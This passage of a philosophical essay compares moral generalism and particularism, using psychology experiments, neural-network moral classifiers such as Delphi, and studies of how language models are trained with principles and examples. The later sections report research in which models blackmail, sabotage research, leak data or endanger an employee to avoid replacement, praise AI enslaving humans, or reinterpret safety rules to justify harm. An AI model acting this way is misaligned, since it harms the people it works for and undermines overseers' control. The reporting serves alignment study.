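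*Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) also found dumbfounding, in 16 to 20 per cent of people who did computer tasks. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used several stories with people from China, India and a third group of countries, mostly in the Middle East and North Africa. Of the 181 people in the Indian sample, 18 per cent said that what Julie and Mark did was wrong but that they couldn't think of a reason. 26 per cent said the same about pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, so the effect isn't confined to taboos.

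*Moral Judgment as Categorization* explains the taboos by proposing that people learn to classify such acts as wrong without ever discussing why. In 2016 a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults.

People who look dumbfounded may be relying on a principle that they can't defend. Cushman and colleagues note that people might condemn Julie and Mark because they accept the principle that it is wrong for a brother and sister to have sex. Ross thought that our most basic duties are self-evident and that no further reason supports them. So dumbfounding counts against the idea that people derive all their verdicts from deeper principles, such as one about harm, but not against generalism as such.

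Particularists might find Royzman's interviews harder to explain. They expect a good judge to notice when the usual objections to an act don't apply, but the students stuck to their verdict as if they were following a rule without exceptions. The students may have judged this case poorly, or they may have judged it well but not believed the story, as their answers about its consequences suggest.

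### Learning a rule from its violations

Hardly anyone teaches children that causing harm is worse than letting it happen, yet adults judge as if it were. Mikhail and Hauser suggested that such distinctions come from an inborn moral faculty. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Shaun Nichols and colleagues proposed that people can learn these distinctions from a few examples, by noticing what the examples leave out.

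Suppose Maya starts work at a greenhouse with four doors. She learns that there is a rule about the doors at night, and that three people have broken it, each by opening a door. The rule may forbid only opening a door, or it may also forbid walking past an open door without closing it. Opening gives four possible violations, one for each door, and the wider rule adds four more. If every violation of the actual rule is equally likely to come up as an example, the probability of hearing three particular examples of opening is

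$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^3=\tfrac{1}{64}\ \text{under the narrow rule,}\qquad \left(\tfrac{1}{8}\right)^3=\tfrac{1}{512}\ \text{under the wide one.}$$

If Maya thought the two rules equally likely at first, the probability of the narrow rule is now

$$\frac{1/64}{1/64+1/512}=\frac{8}{9}\approx 0.89$$

All three examples fit both rules. But if the wide rule were correct, it would be a surprising coincidence that nobody had got into trouble for leaving a door open. After only one example, the probability of the narrow rule would have been two-thirds. A single case of somebody getting into trouble for leaving a door open would rule out the narrow rule.

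If Maya judged as Iris does, by how closely a new act resembles remembered ones, hearing about more people who opened doors probably wouldn't make leaving a door open look any less like a violation. So if people extend a rule less widely as they hear more examples of the same kind, this is some evidence that they are choosing between possible rules and not just comparing cases.

Nichols and his colleagues found that adults often needed only one example of someone deliberately causing a forbidden outcome to conclude that the rule forbade causing it but not allowing it. Maya's odds after one example were only two to one, so real people probably start out expecting rules of this kind. In a follow-up, *Moral Empiricism and the Bias for Act-Based Rules* (2017), Alisabeth Ayars and Nichols found that experience can change this expectation. People who first learned three rules that also forbade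 allowing an outcome were more likely to interpret a new rule in the same way.

This makes it more plausible that children could learn the difference between doing and allowing without it being innate. But the calculation depends on how the examples reach the learner. If Maya's manager hears doors opening but never notices the ones people leave open, Maya will be told only about opening, whatever the rule is. Parents may likewise scold a child more often for hitting her brother than for failing to help him up, because hitting is easier to notice.

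The people in these experiments also knew there was a rule to find, whereas a child who hears "that was unkind" has to work out whether the remark is an example of a rule. The results show that people can learn a rule from cases, which a particularist can accept.

### When a verdict conflicts with a principle

People who accept a principle may come across a case where it seems to give the wrong answer. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, studied the principle that when lives are at stake, you should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Most people agree with it, but most also think that a surgeon mustn't kill one patient and use his organs to save five others.

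In their first experiment, 195 people judged six short stories. The last story was about the surgeon for some people and had nothing to do with morality for the others. Everyone then rated their agreement with several statements, including the principle, on a slider without numbers, so that they couldn't easily remember and repeat their answers. About six hours later, 67 of them rated the principle again.

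People who had read about the surgeon agreed with the principle less than the others did, by 0.79 standard deviations straight after the stories and 0.59 six hours later. In a second experiment, which 117 people completed, some rated the principle only after the delay. Among them, a randomly chosen person who hadn't read about the surgeon had a 67 per cent chance of agreeing with the principle more than a randomly chosen person who had. The chance would have been 50 per cent if the story had made no difference. So people seem to have changed their minds without anyone asking them to reconsider.

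This suggests they didn't deduce their verdict about the surgeon from the principle, since the verdict contradicted it. They may have relied on another principle, such as one against killing innocent people, and Horne and colleagues think the story brings two conflicting moral beliefs together. It also isn't clear how people's view of the principle changed. People who decided it was false would agree with it less, but so would people who still accepted it with an exception for killing. The researchers also admit that some people may not have thought of "whatever means necessary" as including killing, in which case they only learned from the story what the sentence meant.

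People don't always keep their verdict about a case when it conflicts with a principle. Of the students in Royzman's interviews who noticed that their verdict on Julie and Mark conflicted with their principle about harm, one gave up the verdict and another gave up the principle. Psychologists can find out which belief people usually give up, but not which one they should. A utilitarian would say that the people who read about the surgeon gave up the wrong belief.

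### Jumping the queue

Most people know that they shouldn't jump a queue, but they allow exceptions. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2024), Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and several colleagues asked people when it is acceptable to jump one, using stories set at a deli, an airport and a bathroom. People's answers depended a good deal on who wanted to go first and why, so they weren't just applying the rule "never jump the queue".

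They could still have been applying a rule with a list of exceptions. For example, they may have remembered that airport staff often call forward passengers whose flights are about to leave. Unfamiliar cases would be a better test. Suppose a woman's parrot escapes and lands behind the deli counter. Most of us would let her go past the queue to fetch it, even though hardly anyone has a rule for this case. We might reason that the queue exists to share out the server's time fairly, and that she isn't asking for any of it. Väyrynen thinks people recognise exceptions to a hedged principle by reasoning in this way.

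A particularist will say that we just see that the parrot matters. To find out who is right, an experimenter could change the purpose of the queue, so that people wait in line only because the deli's floor is weak and might break if too many of them stood near the counter. Somebody reasoning from the purpose should now stop the woman with the parrot, the customer who only wants a napkin and the child who only wants to look at the cakes. These verdicts should all change together, without the person having to think of a similar case for each.

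There is some evidence that people use general reasoning where no rule exists. In *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment* (2020), Levine and colleagues told people about a lake and a new fishing hook that catches far more fish than the old ones. The fish will survive if a few people use the hook, but will die out if many do. Only one man starts using it. People were more likely to condemn him if they had heard that many others would like to use it too, even though his own catch did the same harm either way. They seem to have asked themselves what would happen if everybody who wanted to use the hook did so.

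Particularists could accept this as one more consideration that sometimes matters. But they also need to show that someone without principles can judge new cases as reliably as someone with them, which is difficult to test experimentally. Moral competence means reaching correct verdicts, and psychologists have no list of correct verdicts about fishing hooks or queues. They can check whether a person's verdicts are consistent with each other or agree with other people's. If Iris let the woman fetch her parrot and Felix didn't, the experimenter couldn't say who was the better judge until someone had decided who was right.

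## Neural networks trained only on judged cases

An artificial neural network is a program that learns to sort examples by adjusting the strengths of its internal connections. Researchers can try to train one on moral verdicts about cases without giving it any moral principles, whereas psychologists can't bring up a child without ever letting her hear that lying is wrong. According to the philosopher Marcello Guarini, Dancy suggested in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* that such networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules. A network follows rules, such as the one for adjusting its connections, but those rules have no moral content.

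### How a network learns from verdicts

In the simplest kind of network, each feature of a case is an input xᵢ, which is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The program multiplies each input by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results to get an output y. A positive output means that the act is permissible, and a negative one means that it isn't. The weights start out random. The trainer then supplies a case with its label t, which is 1 or −1, and the program changes each weight by

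$$\Delta w_i=\eta\,(t-y)\,x_i$$

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose the label for killing someone for money is −1, the network's output is 0.2, and η is 0.1. The weights for killing and for money each fall by 0.12, so the same case now gives −0.04. After many rounds, the outputs usually get close to the labels. Nobody tells the network why any act is wrong.

A network this simple can't learn that threats disable promises. Suppose a promise adds 2 to the case for an act, unless somebody forced it, in which case it adds nothing. The network could cancel a forced promise by giving threats a weight of −2, but then a threat would count against acts that had nothing to do with promises. Larger networks avoid this problem with "hidden" units between the inputs and the output. With p for a promise and t now standing for a threat, one hidden unit could compute

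$$h=\max(0,\;p-t)$$

and pass 2h to the output. This adds 2 for a free promise and nothing in the other three cases. So a network can learn the kind of variation that holists describe. But anyone who looked at these weights could write down a principle, that promises count unless somebody forced them. A network can therefore have something very like a principle even though nobody gave it one.

### Jack and Jill

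Guarini has trained small networks on moral cases since the mid-2000s. The one he described in 2013 has only 57 units, 24 of them hidden. In each case, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, from one of six motives and with one or more of eight consequences. The network receives each case a phrase at a time. Guarini trained it on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. He found that it learned much faster if he also gave it verdicts on the incomplete cases, and that some networks couldn't learn without these verdicts.

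Some of the cases resemble a story by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. You wake up to find that kidnappers have connected you to a famous violinist, who needs your kidneys for nine months and will die if you disconnect yourself. The training cases included four in which someone allows another person to die to escape an imposed burden, labelled permissible, and four in which someone kills for the same reason, labelled impermissible. Guarini reports that the network classified all 66 new test cases, 33 of each kind, in the same way.

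Guarini also tried descriptions unlike any in the training set. Given only "Jill kills Jack", the network classified the act as impermissible. When he replaced the verb with a meaningless input and added that Jill gained freedom from an imposed burden, the network classified the act as permissible. This suggests that killing counts against an act, that freedom from a burden counts in its favour, and that killing outweighs freedom when both are present. But a network that compared whole cases, as Iris does, might give the same answers, so he also looked at the hidden units.

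### Looking inside the network

Each case produces a pattern of activity across the 24 hidden units, which we can treat as a point in 24-dimensional space. Guarini used a standard statistical method to find the directions in which the points varied most. The direction of greatest variation separated the permissible cases from the impermissible ones. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocent people moved a case towards one end, while self-defence, freedom from a burden and the relief of extreme suffering moved it towards the other.

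He then measured how far a case of killing to escape a burden was from each group, allowing for how spread out the groups were. It was closer to the permissible cases, although the network finally classified it as impermissible. Guarini explains this by proposing that killing counts against the act and freedom counts for it at both stages, but freedom weighs more in the hidden units and killing weighs more at the output. If so, each feature always counts in the same direction, though not always by the same amount. He concludes that the network has contributory principles that nobody wrote down. If "killing to escape a burden" counted only as an indivisible whole, it would be hard to explain why it lay so close to the permissible cases.

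This is better evidence than the verdicts alone, but it has two weaknesses. First, a feature can leave a trace in the hidden units without affecting the verdict, so it would help to change the hidden activity directly and see what happens to the output. Second, Guarini chose the inputs, so the network never had to learn that killing matters and the colour of Jack's shoes doesn't. Given those inputs and very regular training labels, it is unsurprising that the network found regular contributions. Guarini himself points out that the network couldn't detect what rape and slavery have in common, because the two descriptions share no words. A person who learns the concept of autonomy may suddenly see the similarity.

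Thomson's story has also persuaded some people to change their minds about abortion after rape. The network can't revise a verdict in this way. Its hidden units place killing to escape a burden near the permissible cases, but it has no means of using this fact to reconsider its verdict. Guarini suggests that a second system might read the hidden units and put the contributing factors into words. This fits his conclusion from his earliest networks that reclassifying a case seems to need something more like a general claim than classifying it does. A particularist could answer that we need only retrain the network with a new label for one case, and other verdicts may then change too. But the trainer would then have decided which verdict was wrong.

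### Whether a network could learn without any general tendencies

Guarini also argues that the strongest forms of holism would make learning impossible. Suppose killing had no usual tendency to make acts wrong, and saving lives had no usual tendency to make them right, so that how each counted depended entirely on the other features of the case. A network could not then apply what it learned about killing in one case to the next, and would have to store every verdict separately, as Nora does. The argument does not apply to Dancy's own holism, because he allows that some features are reasons by default.

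The argument seems a little hasty, because Iris judges by overall resemblance and so needn't know which way any feature counts. She too relies on some order in the cases, but that order need not consist of a fixed tendency for each feature.

There may also be a position between the two sides. Guarini calls a principle "surveyable" if it is short enough for people to use as a premise, an idea he also used in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010). Suppose we found that certain features had strong tendencies in a network, that it couldn't have learned to classify cases without them, and that the exceptions were too many for any surveyable list. Guarini thinks the first two findings would support generalism and the third would support particularism. He doesn't claim that all three are true of any network, including his own. If they were true of people, that would be a problem for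 McKeever and Ridge, who want a set of principles small enough for a person to learn.

### Delphi

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presented a much larger test, Delphi, as a system that predicts people's moral judgments of everyday situations described in ordinary English. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgments, mostly by white, educated Americans paid to do the work online. On judgments it hadn't seen in training, Delphi matched these workers 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3, a general-purpose language model.

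Delphi could often handle added details. Its output for killing a bear was "It's wrong", for killing a bear to save a child "It's okay", and for killing a bear to please a child "It's wrong". The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), describes a test with 259 situations that added details to simple acts. Whenever people's judgments became more or less favourable, Delphi's moved in the same direction, and they moved by the right amount 74.5 per cent of the time. Training on detailed cases helped. A network trained on a mixture of simple acts, such as speaking, and detailed ones, such as speaking loudly in a library, scored 89.7 per cent, while one trained only on simple acts scored 87.1 per cent, although it had seven times as many examples.

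Delphi is weaker support for Dancy than it looks, because it didn't learn only from judged cases. Nobody programmed it with a principle about bears or libraries, but about 478,000 of its training items involve judging whether a statement is right, and some of those statements are general, such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others". Delphi also started from a language model already trained on a great deal of text, which presumably contained plenty of moral advice. This may be why it reached 86.9 per cent after training on only a thousandth of the examples. Guarini's 57-unit network is a better example for a particularist who wants a learner that was never given a moral principle.

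Delphi also made mistakes that people rarely make. Jiang and colleagues mention its trouble with "performing genocide if it creates jobs". Small changes in wording could also alter its verdicts. When they tested about 8,000 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent of them, but only 0.2 per cent when the statements said that people should have the right. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since the first wording can be read as a description of how things are. It is harder to defend Delphi's verdicts, reported in Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?*, that becoming a robot is "bad" but becoming a cyborg is "acceptable".

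These scores are now out of date. GPT-4 reached 79.5 per cent on the same data without being given examples, and researchers have largely moved from special-purpose systems like Delphi to general language models. A good match with human verdicts also seems less impressive now. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tested four models, all now old, that matched people's ratings on 30 familiar scenarios. The match worsened when a few words were changed in ways that altered the meaning, such as replacing stray cats with rats in a scenario about trapping them, which people object to for cats but not for rats. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and worry that existing tests focus too much on whether a model agrees with people about carefully chosen scenarios.

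### What Delphi learned

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) argue in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* that if Delphi can judge new situations, it must have learned some general principles. This repeats the pattern argument about the word "right", but Delphi could instead have learned a way of comparing cases.

To find out which principles Delphi had learned, the researchers turned questionnaires designed for people into statements it could classify, wording most items in several ways. Delphi's outputs fully supported treating everyone's welfare as equally important, and never supported harming some people for the greater good. The researchers therefore expected it to reject diverting a runaway streetcar from five workers to one, but its output was "It's ok". It classified pushing a large man off a bridge to stop the streetcar as "not ok", and did the same for the sacrifice in each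 of eight other dilemmas.

Other Delphi verdicts also did not fit its questionnaire answers. Those answers gave most weight to individual freedom and rights, and people who answer this way seldom condemn disgusting acts that harm nobody. But Delphi classified all five such acts as wrong, including a family's decision to eat their dog after a car had killed it. It also classified 11 of 16 merely odd acts as wrong, such as putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. And it rejected both the claim that following tradition can never be wrong and the claim that following tradition may be wrong.

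Fraser and colleagues still think Delphi's ethical outlook was surprisingly consistent. But its classification of a general statement is just another output, and the mechanism that produces it may have little to do with how Delphi judges particular acts. People can also accept a principle that doesn't guide their verdicts, but they can usually notice when the two conflict and try to resolve it, which Delphi had no way to do.

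Only an internal test could show whether a principle guided its verdicts. Fraser and colleagues could use Delphi only through its website, but Jiang and colleagues have since released the model, so a researcher could now try the following:

1. Collect pairs of cases that differ only in whether somebody breaks a promise. Record the internal activity for each case and average the differences to get a vector v.
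2. Take new cases of broken promises, of kinds that were not in the first set, and replace the activity h in each with h − v.
3. See which verdicts change. If Delphi has a single state about promises, as the test from Evans and Davies requires, its verdicts on broken promises of every kind should become milder, while its verdicts on theft stay the same. If it judges by overall resemblance, the change should be largest in cases like those used to find v.
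4. Repeat the test with promises that somebody extorted. If Delphi has learned that threats disable promises, removing v should make little difference.

Even a clear result would leave some doubt about what the state represents. It might track how much the crowdworkers disapproved of broken promises, just as Felix's settings might have tracked adults' anger. Researchers have found what they call a "moral direction" inside other language models. Fraser and colleagues report that a phrase's position along this direction matches people's ratings of how acceptable it is. But this is only a scale from bad to good, and it doesn't connect a verdict with any feature that explains it.

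### Adding written principles

Jiang and colleagues didn't think learning from cases was enough, so they built a hybrid system that combines Delphi's verdicts with ten written moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". Given "shooting a bear to save your child", the system rewords the description and divides it into parts such as "shooting a bear" and "save your child". It then collects verdicts on all of these from Delphi and the rules, and looks for the judgment that leaves the fewest conflicts. The hybrid did 3.7 per cent better than Delphi on situations where the public had easily led Delphi into mistakes, and 2 per cent worse on ordinary ones.

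The hybrid also compares several wordings of the same situation, which could help without any rules. The improvement is therefore not necessarily a sign that Delphi lacked principles, though generalists might take it as one. The loss on ordinary cases is small, but particularists would predict it if short rules sometimes override a better judgment about the details.

### Whether the crowd is right

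Delphi's score only measures agreement with the people who supplied the labels, who may have been wrong. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) make this central to their criticism in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. When many people guess the weight of an ox, their average guess can be very accurate. Talat and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat morality in the same way, because a moral verdict can't be checked by measurement. They give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which a majority holds in some parts of Europe. A network trained on judgments from those places would learn the prejudice.

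Someone who believes in moral truth can accept this criticism. Averaging removes errors only if they differ from person to person. Suppose each judge's rating is off by a shared bias b plus a personal error, and the personal errors are independent with standard deviation σ. The average of n ratings is then off by b plus an error with standard deviation

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With a million ratings the personal errors almost vanish, but b is as large as ever.

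Talat and colleagues also found many judgments in the data that weren't moral. Delphi's output for drinking soy milk despite an allergy was "It's bad", which is sensible health advice but hardly moral criticism. They object most strongly to the project itself. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi describes people's judgments without endorsing them, but Talat and colleagues reply that an output such as "It's wrong" is a statement about what people ought to do, whatever Delphi's makers intended. People settle moral questions partly by challenging one another, and nobody can question Delphi about its verdicts. That also makes its competence hard to assess, because competence requires the right reasons. Delphi's verdict on the bear may depend on the danger to the child or just on the words "to save", and the output doesn't show which.

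The management scholars Tae Wan Kim and John Hooker and the business ethicist Thomas Donaldson object more generally to learning values from what people do and think, because "most people judge this to be wrong" doesn't imply "this is wrong". *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) distinguishes systems that imitate human values from systems tied to independent ethical principles. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) concludes that observation can't yield genuine ethical principles by itself and has to be combined with principles obtained in some other way. In *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021), they propose their own hybrid, which states duties in formal logic and uses observation to help apply them.

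They are right about justification. Delphi's verdict on the bear gives us a reason to believe something only if we have grounds for thinking that the crowdworkers were good judges, and counting their verdicts can't provide those grounds. The verdict is derivative, like a belief about Zorro that someone takes from Zak. But this doesn't show that Delphi's verdicts were unreliable, and a child who learns from good parents may become a good judge before she can justify any of her judgments.

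The claim that the missing ingredient must be a principle also needs further argument. A particularist can agree that we can't infer what is wrong from what people think, and still hold that we can recognise a wrong act by looking at it carefully. Jiang and colleagues relied on a principle, as a generalist would, when they tested Delphi for prejudice. They assumed that the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights belong to everyone, and counted every disagreement as an error. A particularist would have had to judge the test's 8,000 statements one at a time.

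## Language models trained on examples, written principles and reasons

Jiang and colleagues added Gert's ten rules to a system that had already learned from cases. Companies that build general language models can combine cases and principles during training. They can train a model on examples of good conduct, give it principles to read, or explain why some acts are better than others. They can then compare how the resulting models behave in situations unlike those in their training.

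### What the developers want

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its language model Claude to behave, and was written mainly for Claude to read. Askell and colleagues say that clear rules make a model more predictable and harder to manipulate, but that rules can't anticipate everything, and following one rigidly can defeat its purpose. They generally prefer good judgment, and want Claude to understand its situation so well that it could work out for itself any rule they might give it. They care more about how Claude acts than about its ethical theorising, since many people with little interest in moral theory handle real situations wisely.

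Dancy would agree with much of this, but the document also contains rules. A few are absolute, such as never helping anyone make biological weapons. Askell and colleagues think rules make most sense where mistakes would be very costly or where judgment may not be reliable enough. Hooker preferred to deal with Gerry, the farmer with principles, for a similar reason. Askell and colleagues also note that so many people send Claude the same message that its decisions are more like policies than individual choices. Before answering a question about dangerous household chemicals, for example, Claude can imagine a thousand different people asking it.

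OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Five values now organise the guidance: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept firm safety boundaries but dropped most of its detailed style rules. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, still classes the five values as principles and rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue.

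OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that the company writes so many explicit rules partly because the public needs a text to check its models against and its staff need one to coordinate their work. These reasons resemble the ones Toulmin gave for the growth of rules in Rome. Two others bear more directly on competence: intelligence alone doesn't settle how to trade one value off against another, and some models can't reliably work out the right behaviour from higher-level principles, although OpenAI says the second problem is shrinking.

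### How a written principle enters training

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, which includes people's moral principles as well as their verdicts and arguments. Developers then train it further. In 2022 Anthropic introduced a method called constitutional AI, in which a written principle enters this further training as follows:

1. The model answers a request, such as one for help with breaking into a neighbour's wifi. A prompt then tells it to criticise its answer in light of a principle and write a better one.
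2. The developers train the model on the improved answers.
3. The model writes pairs of answers to new requests, and a model that has a principle in front of it picks the better answer in each pair.
4. The developers use these choices to train another model to score answers.
5. They train the first model to write answers that score highly.

In the fourth step, if two answers A and B get scores r_A and r_B, the scoring model's probability that A is the better one is

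$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

For example, a lead of two points gives a probability of 0.88. The developers adjust the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

Whoever judges the answers is guided by the principle, but the model that learns from the scores doesn't need to be shown it at that stage. The model receives something much like Guarini's labelled cases. It could therefore end up like Felix, with a separate setting for each kind of act, or like Iris, who compares whole cases, and we can't tell which from its training.

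OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, gives principles a more direct role in reaching a verdict. The developers show a model the relevant safety rules and collect answers in which it first reasons about those rules. They then remove the rules from the prompt and train the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason from them. This closely resembles McKeever and Ridge's picture of someone deducing a verdict from a principle she knows.

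Anthropic has since put more weight on explanation. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* contrasts Anthropic's earlier list of principles, used for automated feedback, with the 2026 document, which explains at length why Claude should behave in certain ways. Claude also uses the new document to write training material. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*, this material includes conversations, model answers and rankings of possible answers.

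### One general principle or many specific ones

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu and colleagues (2023) tested how well a single principle could stop models from expressing a desire for power or for their own survival. They trained some models on feedback from specific principles against such traits, and others on feedback from one principle, roughly to do what is best for humanity. The largest models generalised from the single principle and stated no interest in power, although the principle doesn't mention power. More detailed lists of principles still gave finer control over particular kinds of harm.

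The principle "do what's best for humanity" gives very little guidance to anyone who doesn't already know what is good for people. The judging model had learned a great deal about that from human writing, and the principle indicated which part of its knowledge to use. So although the result may seem to favour generalists, and utilitarians in particular, a particularist could say that the principle worked much like telling a sensible person to be good.

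### What a model learns from flawed computer code

Betley and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a model on one narrow kind of example can change its behaviour in unrelated situations. They further trained GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and gets code with a security flaw and no warning. The examples contain no moral statements. Afterwards, the model gave disturbing answers about 20 per cent of the time to selected questions unrelated to programming. For instance, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice. The original model almost never gave such answers.

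The flawed code alone doesn't explain the change. A second set of examples contained the same code, but the user had asked for insecure code to use in a class on computer security. Training on these examples didn't produce the broad misconduct. The first set showed somebody secretly harming a person who had asked for help, while the second showed somebody helping a teacher. A holist would expect the same code to count differently in the two settings, and the model's later behaviour did depend on the setting.

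It is hard to say what general trait the model had learned. A rule about code wouldn't explain its remarks about enslaving people. A rule such as "harm people whenever you can" would explain them, but not why most of the model's answers were still acceptable. Researchers at OpenAI found a better candidate inside models that had changed in this way. It was a pattern of internal activity associated with text from morally dubious characters, which they called a "toxic persona". They could make a model behave worse by strengthening the pattern and better by weakening it.

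This is the kind of evidence Evans and Davies asked for, because changing one internal state changed the model's verdicts on many subjects. But each of Felix's settings is about a kind of act, such as lying, whereas this state seems to be about a kind of character. This resembles one half of Sandis's view, that what people learn in general terms is about character rather than acts, except that the model learned a vice. Generalists can fairly say that the model learned something general from particular cases, but they can't assume that it learned a principle.

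Askell and colleagues worry about the same effect on a smaller scale. If Claude learned to always recommend professional help when people discuss their emotions, even when this didn't help them, it might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the person it's talking to.

### The same examples with different reasons

If examples can teach a trait that nobody intended, giving the model the reason behind them may help. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested this by training two copies of a small language model on the same conversations, which expressed cheese preferences such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Beforehand, one copy had been trained on documents that explained these preferences by the value of affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a fondness for American culture. The first copy then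 preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

The cheese preferences fit both explanations, as the speech of Quine's Danish schoolboys fits both grammars. Unlike the boys, the two models behaved differently on new cases, and their training differed only in the explanation. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about the examples in OpenAI's new Model Spec. He thinks several considerations already support the answers to many of them, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

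Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared examples with and without reasons on something more serious. In their tests, Claude works on its own inside an invented company and has a chance to blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a colleague, usually to protect itself or its goal. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, did something of this kind 22 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained versions of it in several ways:

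| Further training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of refusing similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples whose answers also discuss the ethics of the choice | about 3% |
| A larger set of examples with such discussion | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

In the advice conversations, the user faces a temptation and Claude only explains what would be right and why. This training set was about 28 times smaller than the largest set of direct examples, yet the model trained on it also did best on a broader set of tests for misconduct. Training directly on temptations like those in the tests tended to fix only that narrow problem. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good conduct can be more effective than using examples alone, and that combining the two seems to work best.

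The comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of reasons. To get answers that discussed ethics, the researchers had told Claude to be honest, to respect established rules and to leave the final decision to humans, and they removed these instructions before training. The answers may therefore have been better in other ways too. For the advice, the most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step the rate of misconduct was 19 per cent, even though the answers still gave advice about the same dilemmas. How much reasons help seems to depend heavily on how good they are.

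Training on a combination of documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs also cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations and what the character was thinking. This fits Jackson's idea that the boy with the dying grandfather could learn from stories about Socrates without extracting a rule from them. But a model wrote the stories to illustrate a document full of principles, so the improvement may not be due to the stories alone.

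### Explained rules and longer lists of rules

Li and colleagues ran a similar test in which a model handling a company's email discovers that it may be replaced, and can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. Before training, one model misbehaved 68 per cent of the time and another 54 per cent. Training them on documents explaining the desired conduct, and then on examples of it, reduced the rates to 5 and 7 per cent. A version of deliberative alignment without the documents reduced them only to 48 and 14 per cent. With enough examples that included reasoning, however, one of the models did about equally well without the documents.

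They also compared three documents that presented the same five rules. The first only stated the rules. The second also explained the values behind each one. The third was as long as the second but divided each rule into many narrower ones. The moral knowledge of McKeever and Ridge's wise person would resemble the third document, while the knowledge of someone who knows why lying is wrong, in Väyrynen's account, would resemble the second.

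Both longer documents, one with narrower rules and one with explanations, led to better conduct in new situations than the bare rules. The explanations did more than the narrower rules to stop the models from reinterpreting a safety rule so that it seemed to justify harm. One model did this 20 per cent of the time with the bare rules, 12 per cent with the narrower rules and 2 per cent with the explanations. In the other model, the figures were 6, 2 and 0 per cent.

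This is modest evidence for Väyrynen's view that understanding the basis of a principle is more useful than having a long list of its exceptions. It is modest partly because the explanations also included reasons for the model to obey the rules, such as the danger of trusting its own judgment about when the ends justify the means, and these are different from reasons why the forbidden acts are wrong.

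### When the examples contradict the principle

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that what a model has read can very easily lose its influence on the model's choices. They invented a shipping business in which a model chooses a ship for each voyage. Some models read documents about dispatchers who followed a charter of seven rules, and others read about dispatchers who maximised profit. They then trained the models on 8,192 choices that were correct by both standards. When the two standards later conflicted, a model that had read about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time, and one that had read about profit chose the more profitable ship 92 per cent of the time.

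The researchers then repeated the training with 164 of the 8,192 examples changed to favour the opposite standard. The first model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the second chose profit only 46 per cent of the time. The researchers call it surprising that so few examples had this effect.

It is less surprising if we think of Maya in the greenhouse, who worked out a rule from the violations she heard about. The 8,028 unchanged examples fit both standards, so they say nothing about which one is correct. Only the 164 changed ones do. Suppose that people who follow either standard depart from it by mistake in a fraction ε of cases, independently each time. The evidence then favours profit over the charter by

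$$\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{164}$$

Even if they are wrong in one case in ten, the odds are 9¹⁶⁴, or about 10¹⁵⁶, to one. A learner choosing between the two standards should switch, however strongly her reading had inclined her towards the charter. The first model behaved roughly like such a learner, and the second did so less clearly, because it still chose profit almost half the time.

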